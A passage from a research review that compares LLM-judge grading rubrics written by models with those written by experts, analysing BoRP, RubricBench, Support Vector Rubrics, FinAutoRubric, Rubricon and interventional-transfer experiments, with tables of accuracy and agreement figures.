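Even if the experts had worked alone, they would still have used a rubric that Qwen3-Max drafted. An alpha of 0.80 shows that the probe reproduces how people apply this rubric, but the result would be the same if the rubric measured the wrong thing. Users' own ratings would be a better check, though few users leave one. Anchoring may also affect the criteria. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), analysts who listed the topics in a set of texts produced different lists if they had seen a language model's list first. An operations team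 that edits a finished rubric may similarly miss criteria that the draft left out.

### How other developers divide the work

It is still common to have a model draft judgments and a person correct them. *RoboJudge* (2026), which introduces a judge for videos that robot models generate, averaged draft scores from three language models and then had people revise them. Other projects try to prevent anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own first judgment.

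Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, a guide for people who test AI agents, applies the same idea to rubrics. The default view hides the AI judge's grades. The tester grades each answer from 1 to 5, explains the grade and marks some answers as good or bad examples. A model then uses the grades, explanations and examples to rewrite the rubric. The guide recommends choosing examples where the tester and the judge disagree, which are unlikely to be the most extreme ones.

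However, the guide's measure of success is weak. It gives 100% for identical grades and takes off 25 points for each level of difference, without correcting for chance. If people gave a 3 to 70% of the answers and split the rest evenly between 2 and 4, a judge that gave everything a 3 would score 92.5%, which Microsoft rates as excellent, although its alpha would be about 0. Such a judge could easily pass on production traffic, where most conversations are middling.

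Developers can also extract criteria from experts' annotations rather than raw outputs. *Thomson* (2026), on the continued training of large models, warns that inconsistent annotations then undermine both the judge's criteria and the checks on its verdicts, because both rely on the same annotations. BoRP has a similar weakness, except that its criteria start with a model.

The clearest endorsement of machine-written criteria comes from Transluce, a research lab whose tool Docent helps people analyse records of AI agents at work. Its documentation now reads: "We no longer recommend authoring behavior rubrics by hand." Transluce also no longer recommends, as the main method, an earlier feature in which a model drafted a rubric from a user's description and a sample of transcripts, then asked about unclear cases. It had justified that feature by arguing that behaviours such as cheating are easy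 to recognise but hard to describe, and that judges take a rubric's wording too literally.

A coding agent writes the judge's instructions and the format of its verdicts as part of a larger analysis. The user can read and edit the plan, but Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that the account's settings determine whether a step needs the user's approval. If approval is automatic, a judge could run on criteria that nobody has read.

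This advice is good evidence that the developers of one tool find generated criteria more practical, but not that the criteria are more accurate. Transluce doesn't publish a comparison alongside the advice, and a company may change its advice simply because the new workflow is faster or fits the product better. Docent's users also mostly want to find particular behaviours in transcripts, which is a different task from grading the quality of answers. Testing whether the rubric itself is better requires giving the same judge both kinds of rubric and comparing its verdicts on the same answers.

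## Experiments that change the rubric and keep the judge

The simplest way to compare a machine-written rubric with an expert's is to have the same judge apply both to answers that people have already graded. If the judge agrees with the human grades more often under one rubric, the difference comes from the rubric or from chance.

The result is easier to interpret if the judge also grades the answers with no rubric, since a capable judge may not need one. The human grades should come from people who used neither rubric, because otherwise the rubric they used has an advantage.

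### A test on wordiness

Sun and colleagues compared two rubrics for verbosity on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers that people have scored on several qualities. One was the dataset's official rubric, which people wrote. Qwen3-Max wrote the other from examples that BoRP had mined, and the researchers kept those examples out of the test set.

| Scorer | Alpha, human rubric | Alpha, mined rubric | Pearson, human rubric | Pearson, mined rubric |
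|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoRP probe on Qwen3-14B | 0.695 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.622 | 0.660 |

The probe did almost as well with the mined rubric, and Sun and colleagues conclude that such rubrics come close to expert ones. But they had trained the probe on human scores from the same dataset. If annotators tend to give a page of bullet points a 4, the probe can learn this from their scores, regardless of the rubric in the prompt. The small difference may mean that the two rubrics are equally good, or that the probe hardly uses either. Giving the probe an irrelevant rubric, such as one for politeness, would be an easy check. If alpha stayed near 0.67, the comparison would provide almost no evidence about rubric quality.

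Qwen3-Max hadn't learned from the human scores, so its result is more informative. It agreed with people more under the mined rubric, even though the annotators presumably followed the official one. But both alphas are very low, mainly because Qwen3-Max gave a 5 to many answers that people had scored 3 or 4. Sun and colleagues describe this as rating mediocre answers as perfect, although a 5 on this scale means the answer is very wordy.

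Correcting the scale of the judge's scores would help much more than changing the rubric. Qwen3-Max's Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by differences in scale, was above 0.6 with both rubrics, so simple recalibration could raise alpha to about that level. With the human rubric, the smaller Qwen3-14B ranked the answers worse than Qwen3-Max did (a correlation of 0.451), but its alpha was higher (0.326) because it kept its scores near the middle. The mined rubric may have helped Qwen3-Max mainly by making a 5 harder to earn, though the small rise in correlation suggests that the ranking improved a little too.

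The test covers only verbosity, which is an easy dimension. The teacher, Qwen3-Max, also receives the dimension's name, which it can surely define, so it might have written much the same rubric without any examples. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they compare the mined rubric with one that Qwen3-Max wrote from randomly chosen examples. The experiment suggests that a model can write a usable rubric for verbosity, but it can't show whether mining extreme outputs helped.

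### What a matched control adds

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the parts of a rubric that judges disagree about makes the rubric better. Five judges from three companies graded answers from three datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 clauses that had caused the most disagreement. To provide the kind of control that BoRP's test lacks, it also rewrote 23 other clauses, chosen at random, using the same instructions.

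On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control. The gain over the control shows that choosing the contested clauses mattered. But agreement with the human experts didn't improve. The change was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench and a set of chat conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

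On all three datasets, the randomly chosen edits led to slightly better agreement with people than the targeted ones, although the differences could be due to chance. Han and Kim would have reported a success if they had measured only how well the judges agreed with each other, which can improve when a clearer rubric leads judges to the same wrong answer.

The equivalent control for BoRP would keep the teacher, the instructions and the number of conversations the same but draw the conversations at random. Someone would have to sort each set of six into a better and a worse half, because the prompt requires a high and a low group. If the resulting rubric did as well as the mined one, the polarization index would add nothing at this step.

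### A benchmark of misleading pairs

Machine-written rubrics did far worse on *RubricBench*, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first released in March 2026. It contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a label for the one that people preferred. The pairs come from existing collections such as HelpSteer3. Most pairs in those collections are easy, so the researchers kept only those that met at least one of these conditions:

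- The request combines several requirements, which may be unstated. Explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
- The worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- When judge models reasoned about the pair, they made at least two distinct kinds of error, such as inventing a step or losing track of an instruction.

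Nine annotators, all practitioners or doctoral students, wrote the human rubrics. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. The annotators and the models that wrote the machine rubrics saw only the request, not the two answers.

Zhou and colleagues then had each judge choose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred.

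| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would get 50% right, so two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Using a self-written rubric helped DeepSeek-v3.2 a lot but gave the five strongest judges less than 5 points each. Replacing the self-written rubrics with human ones added 22 to 28 points for every judge. Gemini-3-Pro was the best at writing its own rubric, but with human rubrics it did slightly worse than the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash. This suggests these judges are about equally good at applying a good rubric.

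Human evaluators also did worse with machine rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, two evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% of the time with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Switching from human to machine rubrics therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by less than 10. This is strong evidence that the machine rubrics are at fault, not just the judge's ability to follow them.

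### More attempts don't help

Zhou and colleagues sampled more rubrics for each request to test whether further attempts would catch what a model's rubric had missed by accident. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics also made little difference.

With two randomly chosen human-written criteria per request, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, and with up to eight it reached 85.3%. Two human-written criteria helped much more than any number of model-written ones, so the models seem to miss the same requirements every time.

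To see what was missing, Zhou and colleagues had another model match the machine criteria to the human ones. Two criteria matched if they checked the same thing at about the same level of detail. The table covers five ways of prompting a model for a rubric.

| Prompting method | Average number of criteria | Human criteria recovered | Machine criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
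| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics-style prompt | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The recovery rates are more worrying, since even rubrics with about 15 criteria missed around half of what the annotators considered essential. CheckEval did best, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people supply.

Zhou and colleagues call the share of criteria that match no human criterion the "hallucination rate", but that name is too harsh. A criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't include it, and long rubrics are bound to score badly on this measure. If a rubric with 15 criteria matched each of five human criteria once, two-thirds of its criteria would have no match. The model's matching is also imperfect, agreeing with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

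### An impossible request

One request in RubricBench is for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB's query language and handles "all the cases". No short program could do this. The human rubric therefore requires the answer to admit that full coverage is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The machine rubric treats complete coverage as an ordinary requirement and also requires a particular parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

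The machine rubric favours a partial converter that claims to handle everything. The human rubric favours the more honest answer, which explains the problem and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. The example may be less clear-cut than it seems. Zhou and colleagues use the same request elsewhere to illustrate a judge's mistake, where the judge chose an answer whose conversion logic consisted only of comments. If that was the honest answer, it implemented little of what was requested.

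A simpler case has the same problem. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, whereas the machine rubric checks the arithmetic for whatever rate the answer assumes. In both cases, the model turned the request into a list of things to deliver without checking whether anyone could deliver them.

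Example answers might help here, because a model would at least detect the difference between an answer that requests the interest rate and one that makes it up. But it would also have to identify which answer was better, and BoRP's mining could get this wrong if the user thanked the assistant for a made-up rate.

### The collapse on safety

The gap is widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs. With rubrics from the OpenRubrics-style prompt, Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred answer in 25.3% of them, compared with 91.3% when it used the human rubrics. DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy rose from 31.3% to 95.0% with the same change. Accuracy this far below 50% means the judges systematically chose the wrong answer.

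Zhou and colleagues show how this can happen with a request for a graphic, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human rubric requires a brief, respectful refusal. The machine rubric checks whether the answer includes all the sensory details the user asked for, so a refusal fails and a compliant answer passes.

The rubrics don't cause all of these failures, because DeepSeek-v3.2 got only 33.8% of the safety pairs right with no rubric. The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. *Support Vector Rubrics* tested Gemini-3-Flash with a different prompt for writing rubrics, and the model got 50.0% of the safety pairs right, up from 36.3% without a rubric. That is no better than guessing, but the rubrics helped instead of hurting. A developer could probably avoid many of these failures by telling the model to first consider whether the assistant should comply.

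### How far the gap generalises

The gap of 22 to 28 points comes from pairs that Zhou and colleagues chose as likely to mislead a judge. One of their filters selected pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly. A model that overlooks a requirement when comparing two answers will probably also overlook it when writing a rubric, so this filter particularly disadvantages machine-written rubrics. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of requests.

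RubricBench also doesn't test rubrics that a model derives from examples. Its OpenRubrics-style prompt contains only the request, although the OpenRubrics method builds its training rubrics by comparing a better and a worse answer. The benchmark shows that people are better than models at anticipating what a good answer needs, but a model that can look at answers has less to anticipate.

*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives more recent figures for 230 of the RubricBench pairs, with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as the judge throughout. The judge chose the preferred answer 75.1% of the time with human rubrics, 47.1% with rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash wrote from the request alone, and 47.0% with no rubric. The figure was 53.3% with the paper's own method, which adapts human criteria from earlier requests.

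Using a newer model helped about as much. Qwen3.8-flash's rubrics, written from the request alone, reached 54.9%, leaving a gap of about 20 points. With only 230 pairs, small differences between methods could easily be due to chance, but a 20-point gap is too large to be chance. The rubric writers were inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better.

On HealthBench, the gap was much smaller. Physicians' rubrics scored the better of two answers higher 56.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Deng and colleagues' method and 40.0% for rubrics derived from the request alone. This comparison is hard to interpret because even the physicians' rubrics did poorly. A rubric got credit only if the better answer scored strictly higher, so ties counted as failures.

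### What example answers recover

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether example answers help. They took the 350 answer pairs written entirely by GPT-4o from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also used PPE, which contains about 10,200 pairs that people compared in ordinary chats. In each test, the same model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

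| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the request and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

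Rubrics based on the request alone made both judges worse on both sets, by 10 to 16 points. Ties may account for some of this, because under Shen and colleagues' scoring rule a judge prefers an answer only if its score is strictly higher. If ties counted as errors and about a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs were tied, breaking them at random would remove GPT-4o's entire 12.7-point loss.

Showing the model eight sample answers recovered most or all of the loss. On JudgeBench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 24 points, to well above its level without a rubric. But in the other three columns, the judges still did slightly worse than with no rubric. Only the full method, which also splits broad criteria and removes those that favour a weaker model, did better than no rubric in all four columns.

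GPT-4o may have taken answers to the problems from the samples, rather than criteria for judging responses. The full method reached 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, and only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning, but Gemini may also have simply solved more of the problems. If Gemini's samples all give 42 as the answer, GPT-4o can write a criterion that requires 42, which turns the rubric into an answer key.

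That would be useful in practice, but it isn't the same as learning what makes an answer good. Giving the judge Gemini's samples without a rubric would show how much of the gain comes from the solutions in them. On PPE, the full method raised GPT-4o's score by 6.6 points over no rubric. That improvement is harder to attribute to the solutions, because fewer ordinary chats have a single right answer.

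JudgeBench and PPE have no human-written rubrics, so these results can't show how close the method comes to experts. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that the method reached 57.6% when rerun on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for rubrics the same judge wrote from the request alone and 83.1% for human rubrics. A competitor's rerun may understate a method's performance, but sample answers alone don't seem to be enough on misleading pairs.

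### Labelled examples

The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* nearly closes the gap by using preference labels. GPT-OSS-120B compares preferred and rejected answers from HelpSteer3 and writes criteria that separate them. These criteria go into a shared bank of about 1,000. The method then learns from about 36,600 labelled pairs which criteria suit which requests and how much each should count. For a new request, it selects six criteria before any answer is available.

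With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these criteria reached 82.8% on RubricBench, three pairs short of the human rubrics. The two sets of rubrics still led to different verdicts on about 27% of the pairs, so the method seems to reach nearly the same accuracy in a different way. It did worse than the human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%.

The result shows that people don't have to write a rubric for each request, but it depends heavily on human labels. When the six selected criteria had equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the weights, which a teacher that reads 18 conversations cannot estimate. Zhou and colleagues also drew some of their pairs from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed overlapping text from the training data, but the method may still have learned the preferences of the same group of annotators.

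The study also provides the closest available evidence on which examples to use, although it didn't test extreme ones. In each round, the method looks for new criteria in the pairs that its current criteria get wrong or only just get right. When it used all the pairs instead, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.6%. This suggests that close cases are more useful than typical ones for finding criteria, at least for a benchmark full of close cases.

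### Why the results differ

BoRP's near-parity and RubricBench's large gap are compatible, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. The probe was trained on human scores, which probably explains much of the near-parity, since the scores gave it another way to learn what people wanted. Qwen3-Max also did no worse with the mined rubric, probably because the dimension was wordiness, and one general description of wordiness works for nearly any answer. A judge couldn't learn from any general description that a particular request is impossible or that the user left out the interest rate.

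The misleading pairs in RubricBench must account for some of its gap, but machine rubrics also have problems on ordinary pairs. On three general benchmarks, *Support Vector Rubrics* found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it had written from the request. The paper didn't test human rubrics there, so we don't know whether they would have done better than no rubric.

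It is less clear how much BoRP's mined examples contributed. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that seeing answers can help a lot, but BoRP's teacher doesn't get several answers to the same request.

### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would vary these factors separately. The same teacher would write rubrics from the name of the quality or the request alone, and then from random examples, mined extremes and close cases. Every set of examples would be the same size, and the researchers would repeat each draw several times. Experts would write another set of rubrics, and the judges would also grade with no rubric.

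Several judges would apply every rubric without training on human scores, alongside a trained probe like BoRP's. They would grade a random sample of answers and a set that people, not models, had chosen as misleading. The test should include an easy quality, such as wordiness, and a harder one, such as the safety of medical advice. Qualified people who hadn't seen any of the rubrics should provide the labels.

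| Possible explanation | What the experiment would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The trained probe hardly uses the rubric | The probe does about as well with an irrelevant rubric |
| Wordiness is easy to describe | Machine rubrics match expert ones for wordiness but not for medical safety |
| Misleading pairs inflate the gap | Expert rubrics lead by much less on the random sample |
| Example answers reveal missing requirements | Rubrics from examples beat those written without them |
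| Extreme examples are especially informative | Rubrics from mined extremes beat those from random examples |

About 1,000 pairs should be enough for each comparison. If two rubrics lead to different verdicts on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.6 points, so a real difference of 5 points would usually show up. Judging would also be cheap, since Han and Kim made almost 130,000 judge requests for about $237. Expert rubrics and human labels would make up most of the cost, but developers could start by comparing mined and random examples. That comparison needs no expert rubrics and could reuse the scores in HelpSteer2.

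## How machine criteria compare with experts' criteria

Giving the same judge each rubric in turn shows which one leads to better verdicts, but not how the rubrics differ. To find the differences, researchers can take a machine-written rubric and an expert's for the same task and match their criteria, correlate their scores, or edit an answer to suit one rubric and check whether its score under the other changes. BoRP's two rubrics for wordiness show why the choice of method matters.

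### Two definitions of wordiness

Sun and colleagues print HelpSteer2's human-written verbosity scale next to the one that Qwen3-Max wrote from mined examples. In shortened form, the two scales are:

| Score | Human scale | Mined scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As short as possible, with nothing beyond the request | The same, and no greeting, explanation or formatting unless the user asked for it |
| 2 | On the short side, but could still lose some words | One filler phrase, such as a polite opening or an offer of more help |
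| 3 | Neither long nor short for the request | Fairly concise with light padding, typically in one paragraph |
| 4 | On the long side, but could be longer still | Clearly superfluous content, such as digressions, unrequested examples or too much formatting |
| 5 | Very long, whether from repetition or from rich and insightful detail | Excessive, with redundancy, tangents, unsolicited detail, or headers and bullets where they don't belong |

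The human scale measures length relative to the request without judging whether the length is good, while the mined scale measures surplus, so a high score is always a criticism. If someone asks for help with a job interview and gets three pages of specific, useful advice, the response scores a 5 on the human scale. A judge using the mined scale has to decide whether the detail is unsolicited or distracting, and might give it a 2 if it is neither.

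The scales also differ in the middle. A plain answer of ordinary length scores a 3 on the human scale, but an answer needs some padding to score a 3 on the mined scale. A short answer in bullet points could also score too high on the mined scale, because formatting counts as a sign of wordiness. Qwen3-Max may not have learned this from the examples, since the drafting prompt mentions formatting and asks for "signal features", which encourages the model to name visible features whether or not they matter.

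Besides the probe's training on human scores, another possible reason it did almost equally well with both rubrics is that long answers usually contain padding, so both scales would put ordinary answers in much the same order. Replacing the padding in a long answer with useful detail would reveal the difference, because the score should stay the same on the human scale and fall on the mined one.

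### Matching the criteria

The simplest comparison is to match machine criteria with human ones, because this doesn't need any answers. In *RubricRAG* (2026), which presents a way to write rubrics using rubrics for similar questions, a language model rates how similar each machine criterion is to each human one. A human criterion counts as missed if no machine criterion is similar enough. RubricBench used a similar measure and found that machine rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria.

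Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that three models had written for HealthBench questions with the physicians' rubrics. It used an F1 score, which combines the share of machine criteria that match a physician's criterion with the share of physicians' criteria that match a machine criterion. The score was about 0.5 when a model rated similarity, but as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. For example, "gives a suitable dose of paracetamol" is similar to "gives the dose for a child who weighs 15 kg", but an answer can meet the first without meeting the second.

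A poor match also doesn't always make grading worse. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024, *Unveiling Scoring Processes*) had Mixtral, an open model much weaker than current ones, write rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions. When Mixtral had the human rubrics for the other 11 questions as a guide, its rubrics had an average F1 score of 0.664 against the human ones. The score fell to 0.350 when it also received up to five graded student answers. With those answers, it wrote rules about keywords, such as whether the student's model shows the kinetic energy of water molecules, and left out the reasoning that the student was supposed to give.

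Yet when Mixtral graded students with these rubrics, its accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 48.4%. With the human rubrics it was 50.4%. Keywords work as a shortcut because students who mention them have usually understood the physics, but students who knew the rule could earn marks by listing the words. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between how well a rubric matched the human one and how accurately Mixtral graded with it. But they tested only six conditions, and four of them had accuracies within about two points of each other, so much of the ordering could be due to chance.

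The same could happen in BoRP, whose teacher also works from a handful of graded examples, though a stronger teacher is probably less likely to rely on keywords.

### Matching the facts

Financial questions allow stricter matching because their criteria often contain a specific figure. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed mainly at LinqAlpha, a company that works with financial analysts. Experts write general guidance once and screen a bank of reusable criteria. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the correct figures with web search and code, and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and recalculates every value. Neither model sees the answers that the rubric will grade.

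Lee and colleagues compared the machine criteria with expert rubrics from three finance benchmarks. They first counted an expert criterion as covered if a machine criterion required the same thing. In a second, stricter count, the machine criterion also had to state the same expected value. The table includes Qworld, a rival method that expands a question into scenarios, perspectives and weighted criteria. The last column is Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often two rubrics rank pairs of answers in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

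| Benchmark | Method | Covered | Covered with the expert's value | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | FinAutoRubric | 77.7% | 60.8% | 0.616 |
| BigFinanceBench | Qworld | 91.8% | 24.1% | 0.423 |
| FrontierFinance | FinAutoRubric | 44.6% | 40.7% | 0.510 |
| FrontierFinance | Qworld | 68.1% | 17.1% | 0.345 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | FinAutoRubric | 93.5% | 80.8% | 0.678 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | Qworld | 93.9% | 16.9% | 0.542 |

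Qworld's rubrics mention most of what the experts look for but rarely give the right figure. A criterion such as "states the company's leverage ratio" covers the expert's topic, but an answer with the wrong ratio can still meet it. This is probably why Qworld's rankings of answers match the experts' less closely, even though its rubrics cover more of the experts' criteria. When coverage is scored without checking the figures, a method can score well mostly by listing a lot of things.

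Much of FinAutoRubric's advantage comes from its reviews. Without them, its coverage with values on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, and the average gap between its scores and those of the expert rubrics rose from 19.0 to 28.5 points out of 100. Even a 19-point gap would make it risky to apply a pass mark set with one rubric to scores from the other.

These comparisons treat the expert rubric as correct. To avoid that assumption, Lee and colleagues asked three in-house analysts which of two rubrics they would rather grade with, without telling them which was the expert's. They collected 135 judgments across 45 questions.

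| Benchmark | Preferred the machine rubric | Tie | Preferred the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The preference was strongest on FrontierFinance, where the machine rubrics covered the fewest expert criteria. The expert rubrics there often require facts that the question doesn't ask for. All three analysts objected to this in a rubric for a question about how many people US Steel employs. Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained errors. One listed 2024 revenue as falling in two Intel divisions where it grew. A low match can therefore mean that the expert rubric is worse.

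The analysts had objections to the machine rubrics too. One rubric gave half its points to the name and start date of a new chief executive, although most of the question was about how the share price reacted. The analysts also disagreed with each other about what a rubric should reward. Two generally preferred more weight on the final answer, while the third wanted credit for each step of a calculation, so that an answer with a single mistake would still get some points.

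The test has some weaknesses. The analysts came from the authors' organisation, and they could tell the two kinds of rubric apart by their point formats, though they couldn't tell which kind was which. They also said which rubric they would rather use, but didn't grade answers with both. Still, the preference is too large to dismiss, and the expert rubrics did contain errors.

The result is good evidence that a model can write a strong rubric when it can look up the facts that experts would require. It is much weaker evidence for a method like BoRP, because the six conversations its model reads don't contain such facts, for example a company's leverage ratio. FinAutoRubric still depends on experts, who write the general guidance instead of each rubric.

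### Correlating the scores

Two rubrics with different wording can still rank answers the same way. Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, which developed Rubricon, tested this on eight models' answers to each task. GPT-5 mini graded the answers with both rubrics, and the table shows the average Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. ProfBench and PRBench contain professional questions, and ACE contains everyday consumer questions.

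| Rubric writer | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| Codex agent, free to choose its own method | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| QSRG, with example answers and any expert material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.300 |
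| QSRG, from the request alone | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.246 |
| OpenRubrics' trained writer | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 |

Rubricon did best on every benchmark. Tkachenko and colleagues report a 9% improvement over Recursive Rubric Decomposition, based on correlations of 0.428 and 0.393. The percentage is correct but makes the difference sound larger than it is. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the two rubrics being compared put about 65% of pairs in the same order at the higher correlation and about 63% at the lower one, compared with 50% for guessing. On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics favoured the answer that people preferred 59.8% of the time and the Codex agent's did so 59.3% of the time, counting only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10.

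The comparison with the trained rubric writers, QSRG and OpenRubrics, is uneven because both use much smaller models than GPT-5.1, which wrote the rubrics for the first three methods. OpenRubrics also received no example answers. The ProfBench results are uncertain too, because it has only 28 tasks.

QSRG's results give some idea of how much examples contribute. Agreement rose by more than 0.10 on PRBench and HealthBench, where the extra material included expert reasoning or a human-written answer. With no expert material for ACE and ProfBench, QSRG received only example answers from models, and agreement rose on ACE but fell on ProfBench. Rubricon's stages suggest that bad examples can help if a model writes them for the purpose. The largest gain of any first-round stage, from 0.362 to 0.388 in average correlation, came after GPT-5.1 wrote weak answers that met the current rubric.

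A correlation of 0.43 is hard to judge without knowing how well two rubrics of the same kind would agree. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three separate rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics averaged about 10.4 criteria each time, but a task's average score varied about four times as much between rubrics as within one rubric (a standard deviation of 0.081 compared with 0.020). So some of the disagreement between machine and expert rubrics probably comes from which draft the model happened to write. Experts' rubrics presumably vary too. Rubricon would be close to the practical limit if two physicians' rubrics for the same question had a correlation of only 0.5, but far below it if they had a correlation of 0.9.

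### Editing the answers

Correlations describe answers that already exist. Skalnes and colleagues instead change an answer and measure the effect, which they call interventional transfer. A model edits the answer, changing as little as possible, so that it meets every criterion in one rubric. A judge then applies the other rubric to the edited answer:

gain = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) ÷ (criteria not met before).

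For an edit that makes the answer fail every criterion, the measure is

loss = (criteria met before − criteria met after) ÷ (criteria met before).

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the physician's rubric has five criteria. The answer meets three by mentioning fluids, listing emergency signs and warning against aspirin, but it doesn't ask the child's age or give a dose by weight. A machine-written rubric also requires a dose by weight, along with instructions for taking a temperature. Editing the answer to meet the machine rubric adds both, so it now meets four of the physician's criteria. The gain is the net increase in criteria met divided by the number originally unmet, or (4 − 3) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The temperature instructions don't affect the gain because the physician's rubric doesn't include them. If the edit had also deleted the aspirin warning, the gain would be zero.

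Skalnes and colleagues applied this method to 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, leaving out the benchmark's hardest questions. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote rubrics from the question alone, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge. Every criterion counted equally. A model reworded penalties as things the answer should do or avoid.

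| Edit to the answer | Rubric that measures the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every machine criterion | Physicians' | Gain of 11% for Opus-5's rubrics, none for Qwen3.8-27B's |
| Meet every physicians' criterion | Machine | Clearly above zero only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Fail every machine criterion | Physicians' | Loss of 55% to 70% |
| Fail every physicians' criterion | Machine | Loss of 40% to 65% |

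An answer that completely fails a machine rubric also loses most of what the physicians wanted, but revising an answer to satisfy Qwen3.8-27B's rubric completely doesn't improve it by the physicians' standard. The gain from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics fell between the other two and wasn't clearly above zero.

The size of the edits explains part of this. Edits that made an answer fail a machine rubric shortened it to 42% of its original length on average, compared with 62% for the physicians' rubric. A much shorter answer will fail many criteria under almost any rubric. Deleting the same amount of text at random would show how much of the loss is due to length alone.

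Smaller edits give a fairer comparison. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to meet or fail one criterion at a time, and the edits to fail a criterion left answers at 92% of their original length. Editing an answer to meet a machine criterion it had failed made no difference to how it did on the physicians' rubric for 82% to 87% of those criteria. Editing an answer to fail a machine criterion it had met made no difference for only 47% to 57%. This asymmetry is smaller than with the larger edits but still large.

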